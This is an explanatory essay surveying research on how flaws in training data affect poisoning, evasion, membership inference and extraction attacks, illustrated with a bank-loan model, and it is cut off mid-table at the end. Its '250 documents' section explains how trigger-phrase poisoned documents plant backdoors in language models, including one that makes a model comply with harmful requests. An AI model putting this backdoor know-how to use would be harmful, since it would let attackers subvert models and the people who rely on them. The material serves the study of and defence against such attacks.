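where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean records. The proof is short. The unpoisoned rule is still available to the training program, and its loss on the poisoned table is no more than this sum. The program picks a rule whose loss is no higher. Since each clean record that the chosen rule gets wrong adds at least 1, the error rate can't exceed the sum either.

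Suppose the clean loss is 0.05 and ε is 0.03. If the worst permitted record has a loss of 5, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.15, or 20%. If that record has a loss of 20, the bound rises to 65%. The clean loss depends on how separated and compact the classes are, because distant, compact classes leave few records near the boundary, while the worst record's loss depends on the permitted range.

A low bound guarantees that a dataset resists poisoning, but the bounds are loose in practice, so a high one doesn't prove weakness. On the 1-or-7 task, the bound was about 20% error, while the best attack reached 3.6%. For Dogfish, the figures were 35% and 8.7%. Some of the datasets that look robust may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

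### How far one record can move a model

A dataset is easier to poison when it doesn't limit the range of values it accepts. Suppose a table has 99 incomes of $50,000 and an attacker adds one of $10,050,000. The mean rises from $50,000 to $150,000. If the table accepts no income above $200,000, one false record can raise the mean to at most $51,500. To raise it to $150,000 under that limit, the attacker would need to add 198 records of $200,000, twice the number of genuine records.

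A false record can move a mean by its share of the table multiplied by its distance from the mean. A limit on the range of values caps that distance, so the attacker has to add more false records to get the same effect. As with the monthly income entered by mistake, false values far from the mean can affect the bank's model based on averages much more than its single threshold. Support vector machines are closer to the model based on averages, since their loss grows with distance.

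Suya and colleagues tested the effect of a wider value range on the 1-or-7 task. They left the clean images unchanged but allowed pixel values above 1 in the poisoned ones. Poisoning raised the error by 2.4 points with the original limit of 1, 3.6 points with a limit of 2, 7.8 points with a limit of 5, and 15.6 points with a limit of 10. The clean error and the separation of the classes stayed the same, so only the wider range can explain the increase. The group calls the experiment hypothetical because no valid image has a pixel ten times brighter than white. Incomes, however, have no natural maximum, so somebody has to choose the limit for an income column.

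They also tried a filter that removes records far from the centre of their class, which narrows the range in a similar way. On the 1-or-7 task with 10% poison, it reduced the rise in error from 7.7 points to 1.0. On Enron with 3% poison, it reduced the rise only from 31.9 points to 25.6. The filter did not change the overlap between spam and ordinary email, which was so large that even false records within the narrower range did a lot of harm.

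The evidence on separation is less clear. When the group replaced some of the digits furthest from the boundary with copies of those nearest to it, the rise in error went from 2.4 points to 8.1. But this also lowered the range ratio from 0.23 to 0.12, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of separation. Suya and colleagues claim only that the two ratios correlate with susceptibility, though they suspect the relationship is causal.

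### Clean error is a poor guide

An organisation can't judge its exposure to poisoning from the error rate it already measures, as two datasets in the table show. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by deleting the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's decision boundary. This cut the error without poison from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the attack still added 33 points. Removing hard-to-classify records in this way would therefore produce an excellent test score without giving any protection against poisoning.

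On Adult, by contrast, the model misclassifies more than a fifth of people before any attack, and 3% poison raises the error by about 3 points. The initial errors occur because high and low earners overlap a great deal in the census data. An attacker can create new errors only among the people the model classifies correctly, and they tend to be far from the decision boundary.

That explanation depends on measuring separation only on the test records that the clean model got right, as the table does. On all the test records, Adult's ratio of separation to spread drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, which would wrongly suggest that Adult is vulnerable. The choice is reasonable, but it makes Adult weaker support for the theory than the table suggests. The range ratio distinguishes the two datasets more clearly on all the records, at 0.18 for Adult and 0.01 for Enron.

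Whether a dataset counts as robust also depends on whether the increase in error is measured in absolute or relative terms. On the 6-or-9 task, poisoning raises the error from 0.3% to 3%, which is an increase of 2.7 percentage points but ten times as many mistakes. Suya and colleagues note that this ratio may matter more where security is critical, and leave it for later work.

### Unequal harm across groups

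An average error rate for the whole dataset doesn't show where the errors fall. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who want a model to fail on one subpopulation, such as applicants in one age band, and work normally for everyone else. The basic attack requires no access to the victim's data. The attacker collects records that resemble the target group from a similar source, mislabels them all, and gets them into the training set.

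Researchers divided the Adult data by education, race and gender and kept subpopulations of between 10 and 100 records. For each subpopulation, they added as many false records as it had members. The error rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit subpopulation and by about 15 across the ten worst-hit. For a model that judges gender from photographs of faces, the increases were 40 points in the worst-hit group and 9 across the ten worst-hit. In another experiment, 126 false pictures produced a 74% error rate on one cluster of similar images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with hardly any change elsewhere.

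Jagielski and colleagues believe that fairness gaps help make a dataset easier to poison. Models often do worse on minority groups even before an attack, and an attacker might find it easier to make a model fail on a group it already handles badly.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, tested what makes one group easier to attack than another. They measured difficulty as the smallest number of false records, as a share of the clean dataset, that made a linear model misclassify at least half of the group. They first generated 1,430 artificial datasets with two features, varying the distance between the classes and the share of labels assigned at random. After excluding groups that a model trained on clean data already mostly misclassified, they had 12,317 groups to attack.

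Attacks needed fewer false records on average when the classes were close together and when more of the labels were random. In one poorly separated dataset, the hardest group that the paper illustrates took 70 false records against 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the illustrated groups took from just over 5% to just under 36%. Good separation therefore made all of those groups harder to attack, but the hardest needed about seven times as many false records as the easiest.

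The best predictor of how hard a group was to attack was the difference in loss on the clean data between two models, the ordinary model and the one that fits the clean data as well as possible while getting that group wrong. If the difference is small, the attacker can change the model's predictions for the group without changing many others. If it is large, the decision boundary can't reach the group without also crossing many clean records, and training on those records counteracts the poison. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it had little correlation with the difficulty of the attack.

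The same predictor worked on 2,736 groups from the Adult data. In one comparison, Rose and colleagues looked at two groups of women in clerical jobs who differed only in their census relationship category. Attacking the group listed as "not in family" required 7% poison, while attacking the group listed as "unmarried" required 2%. The two groups were of similar size and the clean model classified both perfectly, so an audit of accuracy by group would not have distinguished them.

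This is evidence against the fairness explanation, at least for linear models, but doesn't refute it, because Rose and colleagues left out the groups with the worst accuracy, where a fairness gap would be largest. Group size may also be unimportant only in linear models, where everyone shares one boundary. A model that follows the majority among the most similar past borrowers has no shared boundary. If it has three records of young florists, four false ones can outvote them, however many older plumbers the table contains.

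### From data faults to susceptibility

Several of the faults that damage ordinary decisions should also produce these conditions, most clearly random label errors. Suppose a large table has equal numbers of borrowers who repaid, with an average debt share of 24%, and borrowers who defaulted, with an average of 52%. If a fifth of the labels in each class are flipped, the recorded repayers average 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 52 = 29.6%, and the recorded defaulters average 46.4%. The separation between the averages falls from 28 points to 16.8, and the spread within each recorded class grows because each now contains some borrowers from the other.

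Errors in the features widen the spread too. A missing feature can reduce separation if it distinguished good payers from bad ones. Mixed units enlarge the permitted range. If a column lists some incomes in dollars and others in thousands of dollars, its validation rule must accept both 50 and 50,000, so it will also accept nearly anything an attacker enters. In models that base each prediction on nearby records, missing records for a group leave fewer genuine cases for an attacker to outvote.

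Experiments have tested only part of this argument. Rose and colleagues varied label noise directly, but in artificial data with random errors. Suya and colleagues varied the permitted range, but with impossible pictures. The claim that missing features, mixed units and thin coverage make poisoning easier is an inference from how the models work. Neither group took a real dataset, made it dirtier in those ways, and measured how much easier the attack became.

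Some overlap exists even in accurate data. People with identical finances sometimes behave differently, and more checking won't separate them. A perfectly accurate table can therefore be easy to poison if the outcomes it records are hard to predict. Better features can help, however. When Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from a neural network, the attack did less damage as the network improved.

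### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a rule meant to hold for any learning program, not only linear models. Suppose the most efficient program needs at least n clean records to predict a particular case correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N records, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned records (up to a constant factor) and still get that case right. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the true distribution of the data and can remove genuine records as well as add false ones.

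Intuitively, learning the answer takes at least n records. If one record in n is poisoned, a random sample of n records will contain one poisoned record on average, so no sample of that size is safe to learn from.

Wang and colleagues proved the rule for several simple tasks, including one in which the program can only memorise. An example is predicting whether each of 1,000 customers will pay by card or in cash, when each customer always pays the same way and no pattern connects one customer to another. The program needs a record of a customer to predict how that customer will pay, and it takes on the order of 1,000 random records to include one. A table of 50,000 records has about 50 for each customer. If an attacker relabels 25 of one customer's 50 records, the program can only guess how that customer pays. Each relabelling counts as one removal and one addition, so the attack makes 50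 changes, which is N/n (50,000/1,000).

A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation comes close to this limit. It splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. With 50,000 records and n = 500, the set can be split into 100 parts that each have enough data to learn from. A false record can spoil only the model trained on its part, so the attacker has to spoil about 50 models to change the vote. If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless someone finds a way to learn from fewer records. Wang and colleagues made the individual models more efficient by training them on altered copies of the same pictures. This doubled the amount of poison the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

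In the conjecture, poor data affects how much poison a dataset can tolerate through n. If n grows with random label errors as Angluin and Laird's sample sizes do, a table with 40% of its labels wrong could tolerate only a ninth as much poison as one of the same size with 20% wrong. This is an extrapolation, because Angluin and Laird counted the examples needed to learn a whole rule, while the conjecture deals with one case at a time. Suya and colleagues add that n is usually unknown in practice, and that the conjecture can overstate the power of attackers who can only add records.

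Under this rule, if n stays the same, the tolerable dose of poison grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so a training set ten times as large should tolerate ten times as much poison.

### 250 documents

Experiments on language models seem to contradict this. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got more text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

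The group mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To detect this behaviour, the group measured perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

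With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The second share is more than twenty times smaller, but the effect was about the same.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have masked a real diluting effect of the extra clean text. Two further sets of experiments make this less likely to be the full explanation. In the first, the group trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, with similar results. In the second, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small specialised dataset) to make it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely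 changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

The findings cover a narrow range of attacks. Producing gibberish and switching from English to German are easy behaviours to plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later safety training that commercial models go through.

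### Do the two results conflict?

If n had stayed the same in these experiments, the conjecture would imply that the largest model could tolerate more than twenty times the dose that the smallest could. But 250 documents were enough to poison both.

Part of the answer is that the conjecture limits what the best defence could achieve, while Souly and colleagues trained their models with no defence. An undefended model can fail with far less poison. In principle, a developer with 260 billion tokens could split them into 501 parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Since 250 poisoned documents could spoil at most 250 parts, most of the models would be clean. But each model would get only about half a billion tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in the study, and would be of little use.

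The other part is that n depends on the case in question, and clean data contain almost no information about a trigger. The loan backdoor described earlier is triggered by an income ending in 77. If the last two digits of incomes were evenly spread, about one genuine income in a hundred would end in 77 by chance. Among 10,000 heavily indebted borrowers, about 100 would have such an income. Most of them would be defaulters, and the attacker would need roughly 100 false records to outnumber them. Among a million such borrowers there would be about 10,000, so in this case more clean data does make the attack harder.

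Now suppose the trigger is a nonsense word in the loan-purpose field. No honest applicant has ever written it, so no genuine record contains it, however large the table. A model flexible enough to notice the word will learn about it only from the false records. A hundred false records may be enough, whether the rest of the table has ten thousand rows or ten million.

This reconciliation is an inference from the two papers, and comparing triggers that appear at different rates in ordinary text would be a good way to test it. A language model can also learn from clean text that strange words usually don't change what should come next, so n is not infinite for a triggered input. But this doesn't appear to have much effect in ordinary training.

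### Outnumbering poison with clean data

Adding clean data until the poison was a negligible share would be the simplest protection if only the poison rate mattered. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, gives this approach some theoretical support. It suggests that poisoning can be defended against if the amount of poison grows more slowly than the training set. Souly and colleagues point out that studies of language models had also assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models impractical to poison.

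Whether adding more data protects a model depends on the attacker's aim. It helps against attacks that degrade general performance, because more clean records reduce ε, the proportion of poisoned data, in Suya and colleagues' bound. It helps against an attack on one group if the new data include that group, or people similar enough to hold the decision boundary in place. A lender worried about an attack on florists gains little from another million records of salaried employees if its model can treat florists separately. Adding ordinary data does very little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, and can make matters worse if the extra data come from places where the attacker can also publish.

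Clean data may protect a model better when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in a partly trained model and then continued training on clean text only. The backdoor gradually weakened. The rate varied with how the poison had been mixed in, but they had too few runs to explain the differences.

Diluting the poison may reduce even general degradation more slowly than expected. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that in a well-behaved model, the damage to performance on clean text is normally proportional to ε², where ε is the poison rate and is small. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. In the paper's training runs, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training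 length.

To explain such powers, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model in which a few records have extreme values, as a few people have enormous incomes. The training program in this model again uses a range limit, which restricts the influence of any one record. A low limit discards genuine extreme records, which carry useful information, while a high one gives the poison more influence. Halder and colleagues assume that the program picks the best limit for each poison rate.

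The damage from poisoning depends on how much clean data there is for each thing the model has to learn. If every topic has plenty of clean records, they dilute a few false ones, and the damage is proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q), where ε is the poison rate and q is higher when extremes are rarer. If each topic has only a handful of clean records, one false record dominates wherever it falls, and the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q + 2)). With q = 2, the powers are 1 and ½, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage to a tenth where data are ample, but only to about a third where they are scarce. When extremes are very common, with q below about 1.24, the same cut reduces the damage more where data are scarce.

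In this theory, a larger training set helps most if it adds records about topics the model already has to learn. If the new records bring new topics, each topic is covered as thinly as before and the model stays in the scarce regime. Adding web text probably does some of both. The exact results hold only for the simplified model, and Halder and colleagues describe its link to language models as a hypothesis. They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and did not measure backdoors, so their exponents don't apply to an attack like the one with 250 documents.

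## Do flaws in training data expose the finished model to other attacks?

Unlike poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks don't require the attacker to add records to the training data. The attacker works only with the finished model, altering its inputs or studying its outputs. Flaws in the training data can still help the attacker, usually because of memorisation, where a model reproduces an individual training record instead of learning a pattern that many records share.

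### Pockets of error around wrong labels

Suppose a bank's model finds the past borrower whose debt, as a share of income, is closest to the applicant's and copies that borrower's outcome. The training data has 5,000 borrowers with debt shares spread evenly between 50% and 100%. All of them defaulted, but a clerk recorded 50, or 1%, as "repaid". Each wrong entry creates a pocket 0.01 percentage points wide in which the model approves applicants. The pockets cover 1% of the range, so the model wrongly approves 1% of honest applicants.

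A dishonest applicant does much better. If the 50 errors are evenly spaced, one falls in every percentage point, so no applicant is more than half a point from a pocket. Anyone who can misstate their debt share by half a point can get a loan.

More data makes this worse if the error rate stays the same. With 50,000 records there are ten times as many pockets, each a tenth as wide. Honest applicants still face a 1% error rate, but a dishonest one now has to move at most 0.05 points. A model that follows the majority among 25 similar borrowers would have almost no pockets, because one wrong label would be outnumbered by 24 right ones. The danger comes from fitting every label exactly, which statisticians call interpolation.

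Large neural networks often do fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still score well on ordinary test data. Researchers call this "benign overfitting". Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that it can be harmful once somebody alters the inputs. Suppose the data fall into k equally common, compact groups, each with one true label, and a share η of the labels is flipped at random. If the number of records is at least

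(k/η) × ln(k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every group contains a wrong label. Any model that fits all the labels will then fail on every input that an attacker can move by the width of a group. With ten groups, 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, about 5,300 records are enough.

The group tested the effect on artificial data made from two MNIST digits, a 0 and a 1, with random variation added to the pixels. They flipped some of the 4,000 training labels and trained a small network. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. At one level of pixel variation, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates, while error under attack jumped. When the pictures varied very little, the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and it resisted the attack. Most of the altered pictures that fooled a memorising network lay close to mislabelled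 training pictures, as the theory predicts. On the full MNIST set, error under attack also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error did.

These experiments changed the labels directly, so they show cause and effect, not just correlation. They do not show that wrong labels are the main cause of evasion. Sanyal and colleagues say networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise can explain, and that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make them robust. They also blame decision boundaries that are too simple and run too close to genuine examples. More detailed labels helped with this. A network that learned the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and then merged them into broader ones was harder to fool than one that learned only the broad classes.

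A common defence, adversarial training, alters each training input to make the model fail and then trains the model to classify the altered input correctly. This leaves less room for a pocket around a single mislabelled example, so it should discourage memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set, about 9,000 pictures. An ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network disagreed with the given labels on 997 training examples, 994 of which had been randomised. But it still fitted roughly 8,000 random labels, of which only about a tenth would have been right by chance.

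This defence also treats rare but correct examples like mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version cut accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 95% to 82%. Some of the pictures it newly got wrong were unusual, and the model had failed to learn their closest match in the training set. A bank that used the method to protect itself from dishonest applicants might therefore misjudge applicants from rare groups, such as its few florists.

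### A law with a very large sample size

Real data rarely come in compact groups with one label each. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption. Their law covers any distribution of inputs within a bounded region and any model that fits all the labels. Let N be the number of balls needed to cover the region, each with a radius of half the distance an attacker can move an input. Given at least

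(8N/η) × ln(2N/δ)

records, an attacker can cause errors on at least a quarter of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If debt shares range from 50% to 100% and an attacker can move a share by one point, N is 50. With 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, the law requires about 300,000 records, although the example above already failed with 5,000. The gap is far larger for MNIST pictures, which have 784 pixels. If an attacker can change each pixel by a fifth of its range, the law requires more than 10^784 pictures, but the experiments showed the effect with about 50,000.

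Paleka and Sanyal also proved that no general law can be much better. When inputs have many features, they lie far apart, and a model can in principle fit each wrong label with a pocket so small that an attacker almost never finds it. Real networks evidently form wider pockets. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that this is because of the kinds of boundary networks tend to learn, but for simple networks they offer this only as a conjecture. The law is proved, but it does not yet explain the effect measured in neural networks.

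### Random, hostile and human mistakes

Kearns and Li showed that training data errors chosen by an adversary harm a model's ordinary decisions far more than random errors do. Paleka and Sanyal found a much smaller difference for evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. They compared wrong labels placed where they do the most harm with labels flipped at random at the same rate. The random flips guarantee at least half as much error under evasion as the chosen ones, provided that their training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the attacker can move inputs twice as far.

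The logarithm arises because random errors sometimes land in the same place twice. A poisoner needs 100 wrong labels to put one in each of 100 equally likely places, but it takes about 520 random errors on average to reach all 100. The extra distance is necessary because a poisoner can put the wrong label in the middle of a place, while a random one may land at its edge. Random errors do much more damage here than in Kearns and Li's setting because a model that fits every label never averages them out.

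However, people's labelling mistakes are not uniformly random. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, with three people voting on each picture. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, these networks resisted attack better than networks trained with the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

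The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual pictures. The pictures they mislabelled had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an example when it is left out of the training set. Few ordinary pictures lie near the pocket around an unusual one, so an attacker who starts from an ordinary picture can't reach it. Paleka and Sanyal proved that this can happen in an artificial dataset with many rare types, but for real photographs they showed only a correlation. The result may not carry over to a clerk who marks late payers as defaulters, because those errors fall on borrowers close to the boundary, where there are many applicants.

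### Why resisting altered inputs takes more data

Researchers have linked evasion to several data properties besides wrong labels. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers and found that too few records, too many features, thinly covered regions and poorly separated classes were associated with weaker resistance. They caution that most of the experiments used only images, that the theory relied on very simple data, and that papers usually studied one property at a time.

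The best-established of these is the number of records. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a dataset can be large enough for accurate decisions and still too small for robust ones. Suppose a bank has 10,000 clues about each borrower. Each clue averages +1 for good payers and −1 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 5, so a single clue is weak evidence. A program uses one good payer's clues as weights, multiplies each by the matching clue of a new applicant, and adds the results. For a good payer, the total averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. It almost never falls below zero, so one record is enough to classify borrowers accurately.

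An attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.25, a twentieth of its normal variation, would shift each one in the direction that lowers the total. Ideal weights would all have a size of 1, but weights copied from one noisy record average about 4 in size. The 10,000 small changes then lower the total by about 10,200, and the program classifies around half of good payers as bad. If the program averages 25 records instead, most of the noise in the weights cancels, their average size drops to about 1.2, and the same attack lowers the total by only 2,900.

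In Schmidt and colleagues' general version, the noise in each feature grows with the number of features, d, so that one record is still just enough for ordinary accuracy. The number of records needed to resist changes of size ε in each feature grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, so a hundred times as many features requires about ten times as many records. This lower limit holds for every learning algorithm.

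The limit depends on the kind of data. If every feature is a yes or no, the model can round each value to the nearest permitted one, which undoes any small change, so one record is enough again. MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data a network needed to resist attacks on them. Rounding made no noticeable difference on colour photographs.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on samples of different sizes from three image collections. Reaching a given accuracy always took many more pictures when the network was under attack. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network under attack classified nearly all its training pictures correctly, but only 47% of new ones. It classified about 87% of new, unaltered pictures correctly, so a test on unaltered data would not have revealed that it had too few training pictures to withstand attacks.

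### Adding synthetic data

Real labelled pictures are scarce, so researchers have turned to image generators. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared pictures from a newer generator with those that an earlier group had used, though a person can't tell the two generators' pictures apart. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, and allowed the attack to change each pixel by about 3% of its range. With the same type of network, training on one million of the newer pictures gave 63.35% on CIFAR-10, while 100 million of the older ones had given 63.38%.

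Besides using a different generator, the group made five million pictures and kept the fifth of each class that another model scored highest, which left one million. Using more pictures also helped, and robust accuracy reached 70.69% with 50 million pictures and a larger network.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the quantity and quality of training data separately, using seven sets of generated pictures and eight sizes of network. Worse pictures gave worse results for the same amount of computing, and adding more of them helped less. Their best model classified 73.71% of the altered test pictures correctly. Extrapolating from their fitted curves, they predicted that even unlimited perfect data would raise this to only about 90%. One reason is that some attacks change a picture until it no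 longer shows what its label says. Three team members looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that the best model got wrong. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy on the whole set was also about 90%.

"Quality" in this work means how closely a set of generated pictures resembles real ones. The experiments give good evidence that unrealistic training data weaken resistance to evasion, but they did not vary label accuracy or the number of missing values. The benefit applies to models that go through adversarial training, where the extra pictures expose the model to more ways it can fail. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a generator's internal representations can improve adversarial training, as well as the pictures it supplies.

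For models trained in the usual way, the evidence is weaker. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against attacks that used masks, unusual styles and other image changes made without access to the model. The attacks' success rate was about 3 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower for models ten times larger. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were nearly as robust.

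Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training data matters more than volume. Their data are consistent with that but can't establish it, because the models also differed in design and training method, and those trained on more data tended to be larger. Isolating the effect of selection would require training the same model on selected and unselected versions of one collection.

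### Unusual and mislabelled records are easier to identify

Membership inference shows an attacker only that a record was in the training set, but that can be sensitive. If every record came from a patient with the same disease, for example, the attacker learns that the person has had that disease. The attack relies on models making more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

In a strong version of the attack, called LiRA, the attacker trains many models on random samples of similar data, some with the record and some without it, and measures how confident each model is about the record. The attacker then checks whether the real model's confidence better fits the models trained with the record or those trained without it.

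If a record resembles many others, a model trained with it behaves almost the same as one trained without it. But if a borrower is wrongly labelled "repaid", nothing else in the table would lead a model to predict "repaid" for that borrower, so a confident "repaid" suggests the record was in the training data. The same memorised label that creates an error attackers can exploit to evade the model can therefore also reveal that the record was used in training.

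In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used 200,000 trained models to measure how exposed each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures was to privacy attacks. Two independent halves of the experiment ranked the pictures almost identically, so the differences in exposure are well measured. The most exposed pictures were generally outliers, which were atypical or in some cases mislabelled. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, also describes more strongly memorised records as typically more open to privacy attacks. The link with wrong labels is less certain, because Carlini and colleagues observed it among the exposed pictures and did not mislabel records to measure the effect on exposure.

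### Removing exposed records can expose others

When a few outliers carry most of the risk, deleting them can lower the overall risk but make the remaining data easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues deleted the 5,000 most exposed pictures from a training set of 50,000 and trained new models on the rest. They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures that were not in the training set. Before the deletion, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of all the training pictures but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were later kept. After the deletion, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000, six times as many as before.

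Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of outliers exposes another. The table of eight loans shows how this can happen. An outsider who knows record 6 can work out record 8 from the 40% threshold. If the bank deletes both records, the threshold is still 40%, but it now lies halfway between record 5, at 30%, and record 2, at 50%. An outsider who knows record 2 can then work out record 5.

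Neural networks don't depend on two records in this way, so the researchers checked other explanations. Deleting 5,000 random pictures left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. When the researchers filled the gap left by the original deletion with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, the remaining pictures were still exposed, so the deletion hadn't simply freed up room in the network to memorise them.

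The effect is local. The group picked ten pictures that had become much easier to identify and, for each one, deleted only the 25 pictures that most affected its privacy. This raised the attack's average accuracy from 71% to 82%, compared with 90% after deleting all 5,000. An unusual picture apparently stands out less when the training set contains even stranger pictures of a similar kind.

The people most exposed by a model have the most reason to ask a company to remove their data from it, but granting their requests may expose somebody else. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could request deletions chosen to expose a particular person. Because deletions can change who is exposed, a privacy test holds only for the exact dataset that the company tested.

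The experiment doesn't show that correcting wrong labels has the same drawback. The group deleted whole pictures, most of which had correct labels, whereas a corrected record stays in the training data and can still protect its neighbours. The random CIFAR-100 pictures protected nothing, which also suggests that a record unrelated to those around it gives them little protection.

### Repeated text

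Duplicates can make membership inference harder or easier. If the training set contains two copies of a picture and the attacker asks about one of them, the other makes the model confident whether or not it was trained on the copy in question. Carlini and colleagues found five pictures that duplicates had hidden in this way, and deleting the one or two duplicates of each raised the attack's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But duplicates help an attacker who wants to know whether the picture was in the training set at all, because the training set then had either two copies or none.

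For language models, the greater concern is training-data extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to output passages of its training text word for word. These passages could include names, addresses or passwords, and the attacker doesn't need to know them beforehand. Extraction is much easier when a passage appears many times in the training data, because the model is more likely to memorize the exact wording with each copy it trains on.

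*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This correlation doesn't establish that repetition causes memorisation, because the kinds of text people repeat most, such as stock phrases, may be easier to memorise anyway. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of repetition by training models on the same web collection with and without its duplicates, which included one 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times. The models trained without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often and were no less accurate.

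A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) later studied larger models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*. This fits the evidence on duplicates, since famous books are widely copied and quoted on the web, but the study did not vary the number of copies.

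Membership inference has proved harder against language models than extraction of repeated text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the attack scored a random training document above a random outside document less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such models train on most documents only once, among billions of words, so each of these documents leaves much less of a trace than a picture that a small network trains on repeatedly.

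## When does poor data make a system an attractive target?

A system's attractiveness is what an attacker expects to gain from an attack minus the money and effort required, so it depends on more than the system's susceptibility. For example, if somebody trains a program on eight careless notes about which friends paid them back for lunch, one false note could ruin it, but nobody would gain much by adding one.

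### Gain, cost and penalty

For an attacker who weighs gains against costs, an attack pays when

p × V > C + q × F,

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty.

Suppose the members of a gang want a small bank's model to approve loans that they will never repay. They have a 30% chance of gaining $20,000, so their expected gain is $6,000. Preparing the false records costs $1,000, and a 1% risk of a penalty equivalent to $50,000 adds an expected loss of $500. On average, the attack earns the gang $4,500. If the bank cleans its data and cuts the chance of success to 10%, the attack still earns $500 on average. Below a 7.5% chance, the attack is no longer profitable because the expected gain is less than the $1,500 of cost and risk.

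Different weaknesses change different terms:

| Weakness | How it helps the attacker | How it can hinder the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can contribute data | C falls, because there is no need to break in; F may fall too, if contributing is legal | Many honest people may contribute as well, which lowers p |
| Nobody knows where records came from | q falls, because nobody can trace the poison; p rises, because the defender can't remove everything from a bad source | Little or nothing |
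| Thin coverage of a group or topic | p rises, because there are few genuine records to outweigh | V falls if the topic matters to few people |
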